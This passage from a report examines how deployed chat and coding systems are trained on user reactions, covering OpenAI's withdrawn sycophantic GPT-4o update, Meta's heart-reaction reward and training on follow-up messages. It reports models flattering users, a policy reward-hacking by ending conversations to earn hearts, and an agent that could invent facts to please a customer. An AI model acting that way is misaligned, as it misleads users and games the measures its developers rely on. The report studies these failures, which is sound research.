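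Operators' verdicts were more useful for training the critic, which learned to predict whether an operator would accept a proposed action. When the critic approved an action, it was right 74.7% of the time, compared with 70.8% for a rule based on the policy's confidence. Label errors may do less harm in critic training than in preference training. If the critic blocks a good action, an operator has to spend time on it, but the policy does not learn to avoid that action.

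### What the companies' A/B tests can show

Borovkov and colleagues ran three A/B tests with real customers. They measured operators' active time per customer, counting a fully automated session as zero.

| Comparison | Customers per group | Operator time before | Operator time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators alone, then partial automation | 15,500 | 227 s | 139 s |
| Scripted chatbot, then partial automation | 77,000 | 125 s | 105 s |
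| Operator confirms the last step, then no confirmation | 17,000 | 188 s | 150 s |

In these comparisons, "before" and "after" refer to two groups of customers served over the same period. Operator time was lower in the "after" group by 39% in the first test, 16% in the second and 20% in the third. The paper gives 25% for the third test, which is the time saved as a share of the "after" group's shorter time. Trained reviewers found no significant difference in service quality. In automation mode, the system handled 45% of sessions without an operator.

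Because customers were randomly assigned to groups, the tests are good evidence that the system saved operators' time. They do not show how much of the saving came from learning from corrections, since the new system also included imitation of ordinary work, a critic and permission to act alone. To measure the effect of the corrections, T-Tech would have to compare policies that differ only in whether they were trained on corrections, giving each to a separate group of customers. Similarly, Cursor has not published a live comparison between its five-hour loop and a model trained less often on the same user reactions.

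The results also depend on what a company measures. Saving operators' time does not necessarily save customers' time, and an edit that stays in a codebase may still be bad code. Jain writes in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that Cursor looks for consistent changes across several measures rather than relying on one. Its live tests have revealed cases where an automatic grader rated the agent's work as good but developers found the agent worse to use.

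Short tests can miss gradual changes in a model that keeps learning. Suppose every update makes Composer 0.5% less likely to edit code, too little to notice when comparing one version with the next. After 50 updates, or about ten days at five hours per update, it would make 22% fewer edits. A developer could detect this by keeping a small, randomly chosen group of users on an older version and comparing the newest version with it.

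## Deployed chat services trained on users' reactions

Someone who asks a chatbot for advice may never find out that a pleasing answer was wrong, whereas a programmer who accepts faulty code will often have to fix it later. The advice-seeker's thumbs-up can still train the model. OpenAI added such ratings to the training of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. Researchers at Meta have described two other ways to train on user feedback, one using heart emojis and the other using follow-up messages. In all three cases, the feedback trained a single model.

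### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The main account of the episode is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's responses with several reward signals, and the signals' relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. It also included fresher data and changes to how the model uses memory.

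In its "early assessment", OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone but may have contributed to sycophancy when combined with the others. It believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback can sometimes favour agreeable responses, so it "likely" amplified the shift. Memory made the problem worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

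Changes that look harmless when tested alone can add up. Suppose the main reward scores an honest reply 0.2 higher than a flattering one, and three changes each favour the flattering reply by 0.08. Any one change leaves the honest reply ahead by 0.12, but all three together put the flattering reply ahead by 0.04, so training favours flattery.

OpenAI did not publish the weights or a comparison with a model trained without the thumbs data, so outsiders cannot tell how much that reward contributed. It is also unclear how new the practice was. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used the thumbs data this way before, since it had collected the data for years. But OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes learning from such ratings as a normal part of how it teaches its models.

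### Why the tests looked good

OpenAI's updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company's offline tests covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests it used to approve releases specifically measured sycophancy.

The A/B tests also looked good, because the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. These tests counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two responses, and usage. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on tests that count them, so these tests were unlikely to reveal a fault in the ratings.

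Some expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy itself. According to a New York Times investigation, also published in Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found this version too eager to validate users and keep conversations going. Four employees said that users preferred its responses and were more likely to return daily. OpenAI released it because of the users' reactions and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

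The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use, including user feedback, that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try models earlier, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

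### What OpenAI has said since

In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it had "changed how we use feedback", without specifying how, and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It also said it looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But if the employees were right that the sycophantic version increased return visits, this measure would not have exposed the April problem.

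OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward when training its next main model, GPT-5, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These figures depend on OpenAI's definition of sycophancy, which may be close to what the model learned to avoid. An outside audit, *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, also found less sycophancy and more pushback from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in the chat interface, but substantial negative behaviour remained. GPT-4o's negative behaviour was nearly twice as intense through the developer interface as in the chat interface, so automated tests may not reflect what users experience.

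OpenAI has continued to change ChatGPT in response to user feedback. It withdrew GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, then brought the model back after some paying users said they preferred its style. It later retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). After complaints that GPT-5 felt too formal, OpenAI made it warmer and reported no rise in sycophancy in internal tests, according to the announcement quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a forum discussion. OpenAI also wrote in its release notes that a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant "directly reflects user feedback" on tone and conversational flow. These announcements do not show that OpenAI still trains on thumbs-up ratings, because developers can use feedback to decide what to change without using it as a reward.

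### Sycophancy without live feedback

The problem may also have sources other than thumbs-up ratings. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), the Star's copy of the New York Times story, dates one of the first warning signs to March 2025, before the April update. OpenAI's leaders were receiving emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

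Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each training stage of three openly documented models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their three tests covered giving in to false corrections, agreeing with users' opinions, and flattering people who asked for advice. After the models had learned to imitate worked examples, but before any preference training, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four.

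These models were trained on offline preference data, so the experiment does not measure the effect of live thumbs-up ratings. It is also consistent with OpenAI's account, in which the main reward had been restraining an existing tendency. But it suggests that removing user ratings from the reward would not by itself make a model honest.

### Learning from heart reactions

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe training on users' approval in much more detail. Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold a message to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one.

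The researchers chose hearts partly because users who gave them were more likely to keep using the chatbot. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of first-day messages with a heart, the odds that the user was still active in the second week rose by 8%, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. If half the users would otherwise have remained active, an 8% rise in the odds would increase that share to about 52%. The correlation may not be causal, because people who already enjoy the chatbot may both give more hearts and return more often.

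Han and colleagues trained a reward model, P[Love], to predict whether a response would receive a heart. Each of the million training examples contained a response, up to ten earlier turns of conversation, and a label *s* of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. If *p* is the predicted probability of a heart, the loss is

$$L=-s\log p-(1-s)\log(1-p)$$

If the model predicts a 10% chance of a heart, its loss is 2.30 when the user added one and 0.11 when the user did not. Hearts are so rare that a model could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting none, so the researchers raised the share of examples with hearts in the training data to 10%. This makes the predicted probabilities too high for real conversations, but the model can still use them to rank responses. A label of 0, meaning no heart, covers both dissatisfied users and satisfied users who did not bother to react.

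Users also give hearts to single responses rather than comparing pairs. To test the effect of this, Han and colleagues took an existing set of preference pairs and kept only one response from each. A reward model trained on these single responses was about 3% less accurate at choosing between two answers than one trained on the full pairs. Live reactions to single responses can therefore train a useful reward model, at least if they are as reliable as the labels in that dataset.

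### Balancing hearts with helpfulness and safety

The policy was a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. It was trained on three tasks, each with its own prompts and reward model. The rewards for helpfulness and safety came from paid annotators' judgements, and the third came from P[Love]. The policy generated four new responses to each prompt, and training used the one selected using the reward, with the usual KL penalty. The reward models stayed fixed, so users did not judge the new responses during training.

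The weights were 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. The researchers trained three versions, with weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on P[Love], and randomly assigned real users to them. Each version received at least a million prompts.

| Measure | Love weight 0 | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
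| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

With these gains, a million prompts would receive about 1,097 or 1,280 hearts instead of 1,000. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 1% to 19% for the smaller gain and from 19% to 37% for the larger one. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person can send many.

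On the Bradley-Terry scale, the 0.25 fall in the helpfulness score means annotators would prefer the original model's answer to the most heavily optimised version's about 56% of the time, or about 52% with the lower weight.

Before the live test, Han and colleagues checked whether their reward model, P[Love], could predict how users would react to a new model. They used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts, and found a correlation of 0.95 between the average scores and changes in the live rate of heart reactions. Before releasing an update, a developer could therefore use P[Love] to reject one that users would like less. But none of the ten versions had been trained directly on P[Love], and past accuracy is a weaker guide for a policy that can exploit the reward model's errors. In the live test, the score still ranked the three versions correctly.

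### Saying goodbye to earn a heart

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. These hearts may have been responses to the whole conversation, but P[Love] learned to associate them with the farewell.

The policy exploited this. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, and the version with the higher weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times, that version kept saying goodbye. A test that counted hearts would not necessarily reveal this reward hacking.

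The reward model also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because users rarely reward a chatbot for refusing. Filtering such examples out of its training data helped only a little, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward. P[Love] was also poor at telling true answers from false ones. Han and colleagues concluded that it was likely to be useful only for improving tone or style.

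Under a weighted sum, an extra-warm farewell can compensate for an unhelpful answer, so they suggest rewarding hearts only when a response meets a minimum helpfulness score. They have not yet tested this.

### Learning from follow-up messages

A reply such as "add some numbers" gives the developer more information than a heart reaction. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses such replies in a method called Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction, with data from WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations between people and ChatGPT.

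A language model classified the users' messages. About 27% were first requests, and 40% were new requests later in a conversation. Another 26.5% repeated or refined a request in a way that contained feedback, and 5% repeated one without feedback. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction, perhaps because satisfied users often just leave.

The first version of the method turns follow-up messages into preference pairs:

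1. Find a follow-up that contains feedback on the previous response.
2. Ask the model to rewrite that response using the feedback.
3. Discard the rewrite if a reward model scores it below the original, and remove other low-quality examples.
4. Train with DPO, using the rewrite as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one.

A language model also reads each user's earlier messages and lists up to five preferences, such as a liking for statistics or short answers. This list, called a persona, is added to the prompt of the model being trained, so the probabilities in the DPO loss depend on both the persona and the conversation. The model being trained can therefore learn to give detailed answers to one user and brief answers to another, instead of averaging their preferences.

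The second version works even when a request has no follow-up. The policy generates 64 responses, which are ranked by a reward model that also takes the persona as input. The highest-ranked and lowest-ranked responses form a preference pair for online DPO.

### Real users, fixed data

Jin and colleagues' method learns from logged user feedback rather than in a continuous live loop. They trained on a fixed collection of follow-up messages from people using a chatbot for their own purposes, and no user replied to the trained model's new responses during training. The second version used fresh samples, but a fixed reward model judged them.

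The link to the users is even less direct because, to avoid training on another company's outputs, the researchers replaced ChatGPT's responses in the conversations with new ones from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model they were training. A user's complaint that an essay was too short referred to ChatGPT's essay, and the replacement may have had a different fault. In some pairs, the preferred response may therefore correct a mistake that the rejected response did not make.

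In the main test, the language model o3 compared each trained model's responses with ChatGPT's original responses in conversations from 100 users. The table shows the share of these comparisons each model won and its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that does not involve particular users. The models in this table did not receive a persona during the test.

| Training | Overall, % wins | Fit with the user's preferences, % wins | AlpacaEval 2, % wins |
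|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 38.2 | 20.9 |
| Rewrites without the user's feedback | 46.3 | 52.5 | 34.7 |
| Rewrites guided by feedback | 52.0 | 54.6 | 35.2 |
| Reward model without personas | 47.9 | 52.7 | 77.0 |
| Reward model with personas | 51.3 | 61.0 | 77.9 |

Rewrites guided by users' follow-ups raised the overall win rate by 19.5 percentage points. Rewrites without this feedback raised it by 13.8 points, so the follow-ups added about 6. In the reward-model version, personas mainly improved the fit to individual preferences and made little difference on AlpacaEval 2. The test of individual preferences may favour personas, because the judge summarised each user's preferences with the same prompt that the researchers used for training.

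Ten people, who each judged 50 responses, also preferred the two trained models to the untrained one, in 73% and 74% of comparisons. But the feedback needed heavy filtering. Without the reward model's quality checks, guided rewrites raised the main test score by only 2.5 points. Variety also mattered, since data from 1,268 users gave better results than the same amount from ten.

Jin and colleagues also used guided rewrites for mathematics, where average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. Simulated users pointed out where a solution first went wrong, based on human annotations, without giving the correct step. The experiment shows that a model can learn from limited corrections, but it did not test whether ordinary users would find the errors.

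Jin and colleagues expect major gains from continually training a deployed model on its own conversations, but they did not test this.

### Approval and benefit

The three methods use very different feedback, even though all of it comes from people chatting with an assistant.

| | GPT-4o update | Heart reactions | Follow-up messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives it | ChatGPT users who click a thumb | Meta AI users who add a heart | ChatGPT users who ask again |
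| How often | Rate not published | About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages | 26.5% of users' messages |
| What it mainly measures | Whether the user liked a response | Warm tone and a pleasant ending | What the user wanted changed |
| How training uses it | One reward among several | Reward model for fresh samples | Rewrites and preference pairs |

Han and colleagues argue that paid annotators follow guidelines that may not reflect what everyday users want. Users also cover situations that no one designing a labelling project would think of, and the amount of feedback they give grows with the service. OpenAI still considers a thumbs-down useful because it usually means something went wrong. In April 2025, early use took only days to reveal a problem that earlier tests had missed. User reactions can therefore be valuable for monitoring a model even when they make a poor reward.

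The main objection to training on users' reactions is that people may approve of an answer that does them no good. The simulated experiments on manipulation showed how a model could learn to exploit this. In Meta's live test, hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship, where a correct answer is often hard to define. Sycophancy may also be more common in such conversations. According to Anthropic figures that Willison quoted in May 2026, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations about personal guidance overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% about spirituality.

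Follow-up messages are more informative, but the objection still applies. If a user asks for a kinder opinion of a weak business plan, the rewrite may contain undeserved praise, and training would then favour that praise. Jin and colleagues instruct the model to keep its rewrites safe and ethical whatever the user asks, but a flattering answer can be both. Measuring benefit would require later evidence, such as whether the advice worked, which chat companies rarely have.

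### What changes with several agents

In these experiments, one model wrote the response that users judged, so the developers did not have to divide the reward. Of these services, GPT-5 is the closest to a multi-agent system. Its router sends each request to a fast model or a slower reasoning model. OpenAI continuously trains the router on live signals, including when users switch models, which responses they prefer, and measured correctness. Switching models is feedback on the router's choice in particular. At the support desk, a customer who asks for the technical team instead of billing would also be showing that the router had made a mistake. However, GPT-5's router only selects a model, while the support desk's agents must pass on information and build on each other's work. OpenAI's sycophancy results concern the models, not the router.

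Hearts would be especially uninformative for the researcher agent, because they mostly reward tone, which the writer controls.

Rewriting the final reply could teach the writer to make things up. Suppose a customer asks when her pending charge will disappear. If the researcher found the date and the writer left it out, a rewrite that includes the date is a good training example. But if the researcher never looked it up, the rewriting model could satisfy the customer only by inventing a date, and a reward model that cannot check the account might accept it. To avoid this, the developer would need to run the researcher again before rewriting the reply, which the single-model method does not do.
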